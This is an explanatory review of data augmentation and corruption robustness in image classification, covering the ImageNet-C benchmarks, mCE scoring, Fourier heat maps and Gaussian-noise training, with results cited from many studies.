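# Noise, style and frequency augmentation for robust image recognition

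## Corruptions, robustness scores and spatial frequency

Image classification is the task of assigning a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "goldfish" or "school bus". Neural networks trained on labeled photographs do this well when new photographs resemble the training ones. They do much worse when sensor noise, camera shake, fog or heavy compression has degraded the picture, even if a person can still easily recognize its content. Researchers call such changes corruptions. The most common remedy is data augmentation, in which a program randomly alters the training images and the network learns to label them correctly anyway. The program may add noise, repaint the photograph in another artistic style, or edit the waves of different spatial frequencies that together make up the image.

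Robustness studies usually test ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) reports that a standard ResNet-50 had 76.1% accuracy on ordinary test photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, and 39.2% on corrupted copies of those photographs.

Those figures are six years old, and newer models do better. According to *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026), fine-tuning a model pretrained on a very large dataset can make it substantially more robust than training from scratch. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that Meta's new vision model, trained on unlabeled images, was the most robust to corruptions of the models compared. But in *SwordBench* (2026), the accuracy of CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions,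 still drops visibly once Gaussian noise reaches the third of five strengths. Augmentation remains a main defense, and *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) lists it as a dominant direction of research.

### The benchmarks

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the test set used for the 39.2% figure, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They wrote 15 corruption algorithms and ran each at five severities over the ImageNet validation images, producing 75 corrupted versions of the set. The table shows the accuracy that Rusak and colleagues measured for the standard ResNet-50 on each corruption, averaged over severities. The group means are calculated from their numbers.

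| Group | Corruptions, with ResNet-50 accuracy (%) | Group mean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 29.3, shot 27.0, impulse 23.8 | 26.7 |
| Blur | defocus 38.7, frosted glass 26.8, motion 38.7, zoom 36.2 | 35.1 |
| Weather | snow 32.5, frost 38.1, fog 45.8, brightness 68.0 | 46.1 |
| Digital | contrast 39.1, elastic 45.2, pixelation 44.8, JPEG 53.4 | 45.6 |

Gaussian noise imitates the grain in a photograph taken in low light. Shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light. Impulse noise is a colored version of salt-and-pepper noise, which bit errors can cause. Elastic corruption stretches or squeezes small regions of the image.

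Severity 1 can be hard to notice, while severity 5 can ruin the image. *SwordBench* leaves out severity 5 because it often hides the object completely. Such cases fit poorly with the assumption that a corruption leaves the content recognizable.

CIFAR-10-C applies the same procedure to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes. It takes much less compute to run, so researchers test many methods on it first.

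### Keeping the test corruptions out of training

Training a network on Gaussian noise improves its performance on Gaussian noise, but this is weak evidence of how it would handle an unforeseen corruption. The benchmark's first version, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), barred training on any of the 75 corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich relaxed this rule a year later. They discourage such training, ask researchers who do it to say so, and allow training on other distortions such as uniform noise. They also supply four extra corruptions for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. They base their reasoning partly on a 2016 experiment by Vasiljevic and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on one type of blur did not generalize to other blurs.

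Leaving only the tested corruption out of training is not enough to test generalization, because several of the 15 corruptions closely resemble others in the set. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained CIFAR-10 networks on every corruption except one and tested them on the missing one. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 90.2% on impulse noise and from 56.8% to 85.0% on glass blur. It rose by less than a percentage point on fog, which has no close match in the set, and fell by about one point on brightness.

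In practice, it is hard to decide which augmentations are too similar to the test corruptions. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) blends several chains of simple image operations with the original image. It takes these operations from AutoAugment, an earlier method that searches for a good mix of transformations, but excludes contrast, color, brightness, sharpness and Cutout (which blanks a patch) to avoid overlap with ImageNet-C. Yin and colleagues used AutoAugment itself and removed only brightness and contrast.

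Hendrycks and colleagues also kept posterize, which stores each color with fewer bits, so that smooth gradients break into flat bands. Rusak and colleagues compared posterized images with JPEG-corrupted ones and found them visually similar. The overlap probably matters little to AugMix's score, because in their measurements AugMix improved a ResNet-50 by about 7 points on JPEG, compared with 9 points on average. Still, nobody can guarantee that the training augmentations and test corruptions don't overlap. Rusak and colleagues therefore put a score in brackets whenever training included a test corruption, and they report a second average without the three noise types, which is 42.3% for the standard ResNet-50.

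### Accuracy, mCE and what they hide

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model labels correctly. Corruption accuracy is the same share, averaged over all corruption types and severities. Many papers report a third number instead, the mean corruption error or mCE, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced because some corruptions are harder than others. Let $E_{s,c}$ be a model's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error divides the model's total by that of a reference model:

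$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{ref}}_{s,c}}, \qquad mCE = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} CE_c .$$

The mCE on ImageNet-C compares a model's errors with those of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. Papers write this ratio as a percentage, so AlexNet has an mCE of 100, and lower is better.

Two corruptions, Gaussian noise and brightness, show how to calculate mean corruption error (mCE). From the accuracies in Rusak and colleagues, the average error on Gaussian noise is 70.7% for ResNet-50 and 88.6% for AlexNet, so ResNet-50's corruption error is 70.7 / 88.6, or 79.8%. On brightness, the errors are 32.0% and 56.5%, which gives a corruption error of 56.6%. The mCE for these two corruptions is the mean, 68.2%. Over all 15 corruptions, Hendrycks and Dietterich report an mCE of 76.7% for ResNet-50.

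If the baseline is a standard ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, instead of AlexNet, its errors are 64.3% and 28.8%, and the same ResNet-50 results give an mCE of 110.5. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that "any baseline will do", and any baseline does give a usable scale, but the choice also affects how much each corruption counts. With AlexNet as the baseline, one point of error on brightness counts about 1.6 times as much as one point on Gaussian noise.

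The weights can give a network a worse mCE even when its accuracy on corrupted images is higher. On CIFAR-10-C, Yin and colleagues divided each network's errors by those of their own normally trained network instead of AlexNet's. They also tested an adversarially trained network, which is trained on inputs altered, within a size limit, to raise the model's loss as much as possible. It had higher corruption accuracy than the normal network (81.0% against 77.3%) but a worse mCE (108 against 100). The normal network's error rates on brightness and fog are only 5% and 10%, so the adversarially trained network's 13% and 27% become ratios above 2.5, which outweigh its gains on noise.

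So mCE values from different tables may not be comparable, and the reference model is only one reason:

- Hendrycks and colleagues, in the AugMix work, divide by AlexNet on ImageNet-C but report plain average error on CIFAR-10-C. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) has both numbers for ImageNet-C, which is the safer habit.
- The ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed JPEGs, but some groups apply the corruptions in memory and skip the compression. Yin and colleagues did so for 12 of the 15, and their ResNet-50 averages 50.9%. The ResNet-50 of Rusak and colleagues averages 39.8% on the same 12 corruptions as stored files, with nearly identical clean accuracy. The networks and pipelines were not the same, so compression need not explain the whole gap. In the benchmark's README, which Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness* reproduces, the makers ask researchers to use the stored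 files.
- Starting points differ. On the README's leaderboard Patch Uniform, a method that puts noise into random patches, has an mCE of 74.3 and seems to gain 2.4 points on the standard ResNet-50. The network from which its inventors started had an mCE of 80.6, so the gain was 6.3.
- The list of corruptions varies. Yin and colleagues' 15 for CIFAR-10-C include speckle noise and Gaussian blur but lack Gaussian noise and frost. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) gives one average over every corruption in the dataset and another over the original 15.

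A network that classifies clean images better will usually classify corrupted ones better too, even if corruption reduces its accuracy just as much. Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50 loses 46.8 points from its clean accuracy and AlexNet loses 45.1. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative mCE, which compares these losses instead of the raw errors. ResNet-50 scores 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet. By this measure, an augmentation that raises corruption accuracy without changing clean accuracy improves robustness, whereas the step from AlexNet to ResNet-50 did not. Some other architectures do better than ResNet-50. ResNeXt-50, a variant with a clean error one point lower, has a relative mCE of 88.6.

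### What augmentation changes, and three kinds of robustness

Ordinary training looks for network weights $\theta$ that make the average loss $L(f_\theta(x), y)$ small over images $x$ with labels $y$. Augmentation puts a second average inside the first:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\, L(f_\theta(t(x)),\, y) \,\big],$$

where $T$ is a distribution over image transformations $t$. The label stays the same, so whoever chooses $T$ is asserting that none of its transformations changes what the image shows. For Gaussian noise, $t$ adds an independent random number to every pixel and clips the result to the valid range. Rusak and colleagues leave half of each training batch unaltered to protect clean accuracy, so "do nothing" is one of the transformations in $T$. AugMix adds a consistency loss, a penalty for giving different predictions to differently augmented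 versions of one image.

"Robustness" covers several goals, and Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, call it an overloaded term. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy when corruptions occur as often as they do in the world. Nobody knows those frequencies, and ImageNet-C weights its 15 corruption types equally, so noise makes up a fifth of the score. Adversarial robustness is accuracy in the worst case, when an attacker who knows the network picks the most damaging change within a small size limit. Domain generalization means training on some image sources, such as photographs and cartoons, and testing on an unseen source, such as sketches.

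Robustness to one kind of perturbation does not guarantee robustness to another. Rusak and colleagues tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C and measured 29.1% accuracy, ten points below the standard network. It did better than the standard network on pixelation and JPEG compression, but its accuracy on fog was only 5.8%, compared with 45.8%. Adversarial training raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, as seen above, so its effect on corruption robustness depends on the dataset and the mix of corruptions.

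The border between corruption robustness and domain generalization is less sharp. Drenkow and colleagues propose treating a corruption as a rare draw from the same world and a domain shift as a change of world. For a street-sign classifier, snow would be a corruption and a move to another country would be a domain shift. Actual usage is looser. *DINOv3*, for example, lists ImageNet-C under "domain generalization", alongside sketches and artistic renditions.

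### Images as sums of waves

A grayscale image is a grid of $H \times W$ brightness values $X[m,n]$. The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform rewrites it as a sum of waves, each running across the image in some direction with some number of cycles:

$$\mathcal{F}(X)[u,v] = \sum_{m=0}^{H-1}\sum_{n=0}^{W-1} X[m,n]\, e^{-2\pi i\,(um/H + vn/W)} .$$

The result for each pair $(u,v)$ is a complex number. Its absolute value, the amplitude, gives the strength of that wave, and its angle, the phase, gives the position of the crests. The inverse transform adds the waves back together to recover the original pixels exactly. For a color image, the same calculation runs once per channel.

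Spatial frequency is the number of cycles a wave completes across the image. The lowest frequency, zero, corresponds to the overall brightness, and the highest in a 224-pixel-wide image is 112 cycles, a pattern in which neighboring pixels alternate between light and dark. Sliding the whole image sideways, with wraparound at the border, changes the phases but not the amplitudes. The amplitudes therefore describe how much coarse and fine structure an image has, and the phases describe where that structure is.

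A low-pass filter sets all waves above some frequency to zero and transforms back, which leaves a blurry image. A high-pass filter removes the low-frequency waves, which leaves edges and grain on a flat gray background. For low-pass filtering, Yin and colleagues arrange the spectrum with the lowest frequency in the middle and keep a centered square of width $B$, the bandwidth. For high-pass filtering, they put the highest frequency in the middle instead.

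Photographs concentrate their energy (squared amplitude) at low frequencies because neighboring pixels tend to be alike. Sky, walls and skin vary gradually, and abrupt edges take up a small part of the frame. A horizontal wave of height $a$ with $k$ cycles over $W$ pixels produces differences of up to $2a\sin(\pi k/W)$ between neighbors. At a width of 224 pixels, the highest-frequency wave produces differences about 70 times as large as a one-cycle wave of the same height. Since neighboring pixels mostly differ by little, the high-frequency waves must be weak. Edges contribute at all frequencies, but their amplitude shrinks as frequency rises.

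Corruptions differ in where they fall on this scale. Yin and colleagues subtracted each CIFAR-10 test image from its corrupted copy and averaged the amplitude spectra of the differences:

- Gaussian noise is independent from pixel to pixel, so its energy spreads evenly over all frequencies. Next to a photograph's spectrum that is a lot of high-frequency energy, and "high-frequency corruption" always carries this relative sense.
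- Blur averages neighboring pixels, which cancels fast waves and hardly touches slow ones. What it takes away is therefore mostly high-frequency detail. The same reasoning has reached newer systems: in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) it motivates a hypothesis about which models that combine images and text withstand blur.
- A contrast change pulls every pixel toward the mean brightness by the same factor. The difference is a scaled copy of the photograph itself, minus its mean, and inherits the photograph's low-frequency spectrum.
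- Fog in the benchmark is a random cloud pattern that varies slowly across the frame, so it too sits at the low end.

A network that depends on fine detail should lose the most accuracy under noise and blur, while one that depends on coarse shading should lose the most under fog and contrast changes. Yin and colleagues checked this with a Fourier heat map. They added waves of one frequency at a time to the test images and charted the model's error for each frequency.

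## How a model's sensitivity to each frequency is measured

Yin and colleagues drew a Fourier heat map in four steps:

1. Choose a frequency $(i,j)$ and build the basis image $U_{i,j}$, a grid of real numbers whose Fourier transform is zero except at $(i,j)$ and at its mirror point across the center. As a picture it is a set of regular light and dark stripes. Scale it to norm 1, so that its squared entries add up to 1.
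2. For each test image $X$, draw a sign $r$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and compute $\tilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$. The number $v$ is the norm of the perturbation. Draw the sign separately for each color channel.
3. Run the network on all the perturbed images and record its error rate.
4. Color the point $(i,j)$ of the map according to that error rate, with the lowest frequency in the middle. Repeat for the other frequencies.

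The mirror point is there because every real-valued wave has two entries in its Fourier transform. Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022), in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, write the same stripes as a cosine. In the notation used above for the Fourier transform, this is

$$U_{i,j}[m,n] = A\cos\big(2\pi(im/H + jn/W) - \phi\big),$$

where $A$ makes the norm equal to 1 and $\phi$ sets the position of the bright stripes. A 32-by-32 image has at most 544 distinct waves of this kind, so a full CIFAR-10 map takes several hundred runs through the test images.

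Every wave on a map has the same strength, $v$. Yin and colleagues used $v = 4$ for CIFAR-10, a typical change of 4/32, or 0.125, per pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. For ImageNet they used $v = 15.7$, a typical change of about 0.07.

Their CIFAR-10 maps compare three copies of a Wide ResNet-28-10, a 28-layer network with unusually many channels, on 1,000 test images. One copy was trained ordinarily (the "natural" network), one with Gaussian noise added to its training images, and one adversarially. The noise had a standard deviation drawn at random between 0 and 0.1. The natural network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The other two made far fewer errors at high frequencies, but slightly more at the very lowest. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with Gaussian noise differed from a natural one in the same way.

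The pattern also holds for noise made of many waves. When Yin and colleagues confined random noise to a 3-by-3 block around the lowest frequency, the natural network's error rate was less than half that of the other two.

Other groups found similar sensitivities. *Amplitude-Phase Recombination* (2021) reports error rates above 80% for a standard CIFAR-10 model at high frequencies and good robustness at low ones. Tsuzuku and Sato had drawn single-wave maps independently in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018). Their convolutional networks had sensitive spots in the spectrum, while multilayer perceptrons, which have no convolutions, mostly did not. (Their maps have the highest frequency in the middle, so they look inside out next to the later ones.)

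### Why ordinary networks use fine detail

High-frequency detail helps networks classify photographs if it is undamaged. Yin and colleagues showed this by training and testing ImageNet networks on heavily filtered images. With low-pass filtering, accuracy stayed above 30% even when the images looked like simple globs of color, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes. With high-pass filtering, accuracy exceeded 50% on images whose remaining detail was almost invisible to people. To display that detail, they had to subtract each image's mean brightness and divide by its standard deviation.

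This experiment measures what information the photographs contain, since each network trained on the same kind of filtered image that it later classified. A trained network may not use all of that information. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, filtered only the test images. When they removed all frequencies above five cycles per image, the accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 network fell from 94.9% to 18.6%. A network they had trained to depend on low frequencies still reached 78.3% on the same filtered images, although its accuracy on unfiltered images was lower than the standard network's, at 87.1%. The low frequencies therefore held enough information to classify most of the images, but the standard network also depended on higher frequencies.

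### From heat maps to corruption accuracy

Yin and colleagues compared six networks on CIFAR-10-C to see whether corruption accuracy follows the same pattern as the heat maps. Besides the three above, they trained one with a low-pass filter applied to its input, one with a high-pass filter applied to its input and one with AutoAugment. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the corruptions. The averages and the mCE cover all 15, and the mCE uses the natural network as its reference.

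| | Natural | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | Low-pass | High-pass | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 92.4 | 93.8 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 74.5 | 53.7 | 78.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 87.7 | 47.4 | 76.2 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 77.2 | 80.5 | 86.1 | 72.1 | 84.9 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 81.9 | 88.1 | 94.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 69.2 | 78.1 | 95.3 |
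| Average | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 67.5 | 86.1 |
| mCE | 100 | 98 | 108 | 89 | 144 | 64 |

Gaussian noise training raises average accuracy by almost six points but improves the mCE by only two, because large error ratios on fog and contrast offset most of its gains. On shot noise, the error falls from 32.3% for the natural network to 7.7%, a ratio of 0.24, which is 0.76 below the natural network's ratio of 1. On contrast, the error rises from 17.8% to 43.0%, a ratio of 2.42, which is 1.42 above it. These changes of about 25 points each nearly cancel in the average accuracy, but the increase on contrast affects the mCE almost twice as much as the decrease on shot noise. The ratio on fog is even larger, at 2.80. Without fog and contrast, the mCE over the remaining 13 corruptions would be 73.

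In the low-pass column, a fixed filter with no noise reaches the same average accuracy as noise training and a better mCE. On ImageNet, however, the filter raised average accuracy on 12 corruptions only from 50.9% to 52.4%, while Gaussian noise training raised it to 57.4%. The losses from noise training also appear on ImageNet, where accuracy fell from 57.2% to 47.4% on fog and from 44.5% to 35.8% on contrast.

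To put a number on how "high-frequency" a corruption $C$ is, Yin and colleagues computed the share of its energy that passes a high-pass filter $H$:

$$\text{high-frequency fraction} = \frac{\lVert H(C(X)-X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert^2}.$$

The fraction is averaged over the validation images and all five severities. The filter has bandwidth 27, so it keeps 27 of the spectrum's 32 rows and 27 of its 32 columns. Noise that spreads its energy evenly would therefore have a fraction of about $(27/32)^2$, or 0.71.

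They then plotted each network's change in accuracy from the natural network against this fraction, with one point per corruption, and fitted a line. For Gaussian noise training, adversarial training and the low-pass filter, the change rises with the fraction, from losses on fog and contrast to gains on noise. For the high-pass filter, the change falls as the fraction rises. AutoAugment improves accuracy on nearly every corruption, whatever its fraction.

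The data scatter widely around these lines. Blurs mostly change high frequencies, for example, but training with Gaussian noise lowered accuracy on motion blur by more than three percentage points and raised it on glass blur by 24.

The boundary between low and high frequencies is also arbitrary. Yin and colleagues' high-pass filter discards waves that complete fewer than three cycles either horizontally or vertically, so it discards even the finest vertical stripes, which do not vary from top to bottom. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026), a study of networks with most of their weights removed, defines a CIFAR-10 frequency as low if $|i|+|j| \le 8$, which makes the same stripes high-frequency. "Low-frequency robustness" may therefore refer to different waves in different papers.

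### The fog-noise counterexample

Training on high-frequency noise helps with high-frequency corruptions, so training on low-frequency noise ought to help with fog. Yin and colleagues tried it. They measured how strong the fog corruption typically is at each frequency and generated random noise of matching strength:

$$\sum_{i,j} z_{i,j}\, U_{i,j}, \qquad z_{i,j} \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_{i,j}^2),$$

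where $\sigma_{i,j}$ is the value taken from fog. A network trained on this "fog noise" did worse on real benchmark fog at every severity.

| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural training (%) | 96.1 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 90.7 | 74.3 |
| Fog-noise training (%) | 90.9 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 71.8 | 46.3 |

The model's heat map improved at low frequencies, where fog has most of its energy, but accuracy on fog got worse.

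One possible reason is that the noise copies only the strength of each wave. The noise is independent of the photograph, and the crests of its waves fall in unrelated places. The waves in an actual corruption can line up with one another or with the image, as they do in a contrast change.

Yin and colleagues propose a different explanation. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore high-frequency information more easily than low-frequency information. In their filtering experiment, accuracy fell much faster when they removed low frequencies than when they removed high ones. This shows that low frequencies are informative overall, but not whether a network needs the particular ones that fog disturbs.

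Yin and colleagues put a very mild high-pass filter in front of an ImageNet ResNet-50, removing a single row and column of the spectrum, including the overall brightness. Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 64.6% on fog and from 44.5% to 49.1% on contrast, while clean accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. Average corruption accuracy fell by three points because noise and blur became harder. The paper says that a high-pass filter hurts accuracy on all corruptions, which is true of its CIFAR-10 network but not of this one.

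Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, tested this more directly by removing the lowest frequencies from both training and test images, one band at a time, and training a new network for each setting. Several of their datasets consist of textures, such as tissue samples, fabrics and ground surfaces. Mild fog lowered a normally trained ResNet-50's accuracy on these datasets by as much as 70%. Removing low frequencies raised their accuracy on fog by up to 40% and clean accuracy by up to 10%. On CIFAR-10, the clean gain was 0.6%, barely more than the variation between runs, and accuracy on fog followed nearly the same curve as clean accuracy.

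These results support one half of Yin and colleagues' explanation. The texture networks did depend heavily on low frequencies, and apparently could not learn to do without them while they were present. But the low frequencies were the less informative part of those images, so their usefulness can't explain the dependence. Şirin and colleagues attribute it to a general tendency of networks to learn simple features first. They also note that fog disturbs high frequencies somewhat, which would explain why accuracy on fog stayed well below clean accuracy even after the low frequencies were removed.

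Krishnamachari and colleagues' results suggest that reliance on low frequencies doesn't fully explain the fog loss. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 25 ImageNet classes and tested them on corruptions of severity 2. Gaussian noise training again lowered accuracy, from 44.6% to 35.0% on fog and from 40.9% to 27.1% on contrast. A network trained with a penalty on its sensitivity to medium and high frequencies did better than the standard network on both, with 46.7% on fog and 46.6% on contrast. With half the penalty, it was about a point worse than the standard network on fog and slightly better on contrast. Noise training must therefore do something to these networks besides moving them toward low frequencies. The dataset is small and only one severity was tested, but the gap between the noise-trained and fully penalized networks is large.

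### Changing the strength, the colors or the method

A heat map depends on the chosen norm. Soklaski and colleagues tested a standard CIFAR-10 network on every wave and found an average error of 24% at norm 1, 46% at norm 2 and 68% at norm 4. The worst single wave at norm 4 gave 90% error, the same as random guessing among ten classes. Once many frequencies reach that level, they can no longer be ranked from the map. For ImageNet, Yin and colleagues also drew maps at norm 40, where error was at least 95% over a large area. More robust networks may need stronger waves before any differences show, which is why *Does Data Augmentation Benefit from Split BatchNorms* (2020) uses norm 8.

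Choosing the signs at random can also conceal some weaknesses. With a separate sign for each color channel, most perturbations are colored stripes, and the stripes are gray only when all the channels share a sign. Soklaski and colleagues found that gray stripes did more damage at high frequencies, and colored ones at middle and low frequencies. A network trained with AugMix looked fairly robust on the usual map, but gray high-frequency stripes of norm 2 raised its error to about 80%. They note that earlier maps, including those of Yin and colleagues, had left out gray stripes.

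In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) avoid choosing a norm by searching for a threshold. They add noise limited to one octave (a doubling of frequency) and find the strength at which accuracy drops to 50%. They do this for seven such bands and fit a bell curve to the thresholds to get the range of frequencies that recognition depends on, which they call the channel. They tested 14 people and 76 networks on low-contrast gray images from 16 classes. The human channel was one octave wide, and the networks' channels were two to four times wider.

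Adversarial training widened the channel further, and in the heat maps it removes most of the errors at high frequencies. These results are compatible because the width of a curve is separate from its height, so a network can tolerate more noise in every band and still have a broader curve.

The measure of Krishnamachari and colleagues needs no added waves. They compute the gradient of the loss, meaning how much the loss would change for a tiny change to each pixel, and take its Fourier transform $F(u,v)$. Because a suitably scaled Fourier transform preserves lengths and angles, the result is also the gradient with respect to the image's frequency components. Sensitivity at frequency $k$ is then the share of squared gradient in a ring of radius $k$:

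$$P_k = \frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k} |F(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\ge 1} |F(u,v)|^2},$$

where $r(u,v)$ is the distance from the center of the spectrum, rounded to a whole number. They average $P_k$ over 1,000 images.

With this measure, the sensitivity profile depended on the dataset. Standard networks were most sensitive to high frequencies on CIFAR-10, to low ones on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and to a broad range with a peak in the middle on ImageNet. Adversarial training shifted sensitivity to low frequencies on all three, while Gaussian noise training did so only slightly.

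The gradient takes much less computation than a full heat map, but it describes only the effect of tiny changes, and real corruptions are large. The shares add up to 1, so they don't measure which of two networks is more robust overall. *D-GAP* (2025) uses a related gradient, with respect to the amplitude at each frequency, to decide which frequencies an augmentation should alter most.

*Neural Image Compression* (2023) applies the original heat map to neural compression models instead of classifiers. It replaces the error rate with a measure of how closely a decompressed image matches the original, and finds that these models remove high-frequency corruptions better than low-frequency ones.

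### What a heat map cannot predict

A corruption consists of many waves, and a network's response to their sum may differ from its responses to the separate waves. Soklaski and colleagues ask whether robustness to single waves in some part of the spectrum reliably indicates robustness to corruptions made mostly of those waves. It did not for the fog-noise network, for example.

The question is still open in 2026. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* reports that its networks lose less accuracy than the baselines on a CIFAR-10 heat map and also do better on corrupted images from 100 ImageNet classes. Any connection between the two results is conjecture, because the study leaves frequency analysis on ImageNet to future work. Image size could well matter, since the contribution of the lowest frequency band to accuracy rose from 28% to 47% when Şirin and colleagues shrank photographs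 of ground surfaces from 224 to 56 pixels.

Inferring a heat map from corruption scores is riskier still. *FastDINOv2* (2025) follows Yin and colleagues in grouping brightness, contrast, fog and frost as low-frequency corruptions, and infers from better results on them that its training makes a model depend more on high frequencies. The AutoAugment network in the table above had the best accuracy on fog and contrast, but it also beat the natural network on shot noise by more than ten points. Its fog and contrast scores alone would have suggested a high-frequency bias, while its noise score would have suggested the opposite.

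A frequency profile that correlates with robustness may not cause it. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) reports that training a ResNet-18 toward low-frequency features raised average CIFAR-10-C accuracy only from 68.3% to 68.6% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested whether a network's frequency profile causes its adversarial robustness. They started with networks trained to match human brain activity and estimated each network's profile from the spectrum of the adversarial perturbations that fooled it. The more energy these perturbations had between 28 and 56 cycles per image, the more robust the network was, with a rank correlation of 0.98. They then trained other networks on images with the phases scrambled at all frequencies outside that band. Those networks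 came to depend more on the band, but their adversarial robustness fell. Pushing networks toward low frequencies gave small gains at best, even though it changed the profile far more than brain matching had.

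## Training with Gaussian, speckle and patch noise

Adding independent random noise to every pixel of the training images is the simplest way to make a network less sensitive to high frequencies. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers disagreed about whether this helps with corruptions other than the training noise. Part of the disagreement seems to come from differences in noise strength, training procedure and test files.

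### The objective and the penalty it contains

With Gaussian noise, the augmentation objective becomes

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[\, L\big(f_\theta(\mathrm{clip}(x+\delta)),\, y\big) \,\big].$$

Here $\delta$ holds one independent random number for each pixel and color channel, and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Clipping to that range makes strong noise much smaller. At $\sigma = 0.5$, a mid-gray value leaves the valid range about a third of the time. Unclipped noise of that strength would have a norm of about 194 on a 224-by-224 color image, but Rusak and colleagues give the average norm of the actual change as 135.

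A classical approximation for small $\sigma$ explains why this training makes a network less sensitive to its input. Take a network with a single output $f(x)$ and squared error as its loss, and ignore the clipping. For small $\delta$,

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta,$$

where $\nabla f$ is the gradient and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. Put this into the squared error and average over the noise. Terms with a single factor of $\delta$ cancel, because positive and negative values are equally likely, while each squared entry of $\delta$ contributes $\sigma^2$. To order $\sigma^2$, the result is

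$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[(f(x+\delta)-y)^2\big] \approx (f(x)-y)^2 + \sigma^2\,\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2 + \sigma^2\,(f(x)-y)\,\mathrm{tr}\,H .$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second penalizes the squared gradient, so it grows with the output's sensitivity to small changes to the image in any direction. *Robustness Enhancement in Neural Networks with Alpha-Stable Training Noise* (Yuan, Li and Kuruoğlu, 2023) recounts that Bishop showed in 1995 that noise training amounts to this kind of penalty, known as Tikhonov regularization. A year later, An objected that the equivalence is inexact because another term depends on the remaining error. This is the third term above, which is close to zero for examples that the network already fits well. Classifiers normally use cross-entropy instead of squared error, and the same steps then give a similar penalty that shrinks as the network's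 confidence increases.

The penalty is the same at every frequency, but a network probably loses less by ignoring high frequencies, because photographs have little energy there. This is consistent with the heat maps of noise-trained networks.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, describe the effect geometrically. Suppose a linear classifier mislabels a fraction $\mu$ of the noisy copies of an image. The nearest mislabeled point then lies at distance

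$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 1% errors at $\sigma = 0.1$, that distance is 0.23, although a typical noisy CIFAR-10 image lies 5.5 away from the original. Fewer errors in noise thus mean a more distant boundary between classes. Ford and colleagues measured both quantities for real networks and found them close to the linear prediction. Noise training increased both.

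Neither argument applies well to fog or blur, which don't resemble random directions in pixel space. The small-noise expansion is also only a rough approximation at the noise strengths that worked best.

### Early results

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) found almost no transfer from one type of noise to another. They trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch, each on one kind of distortion, using ImageNet photographs grouped into 16 everyday classes. Each network beat human observers on the distortion it was trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed at chance level on uniform noise, which adds a random number from a fixed interval to each pixel. Training on uniform noise didn't help with salt-and-pepper noise either.

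Training on more types of distortion did not make networks robust to noise they had not seen. Geirhos and colleagues trained two further networks on eight distortions each, leaving out one of the two noises. Accuracy on the missing noise was 11 to 14%, compared with about 6% for guessing and over 70% for a network trained on that noise.

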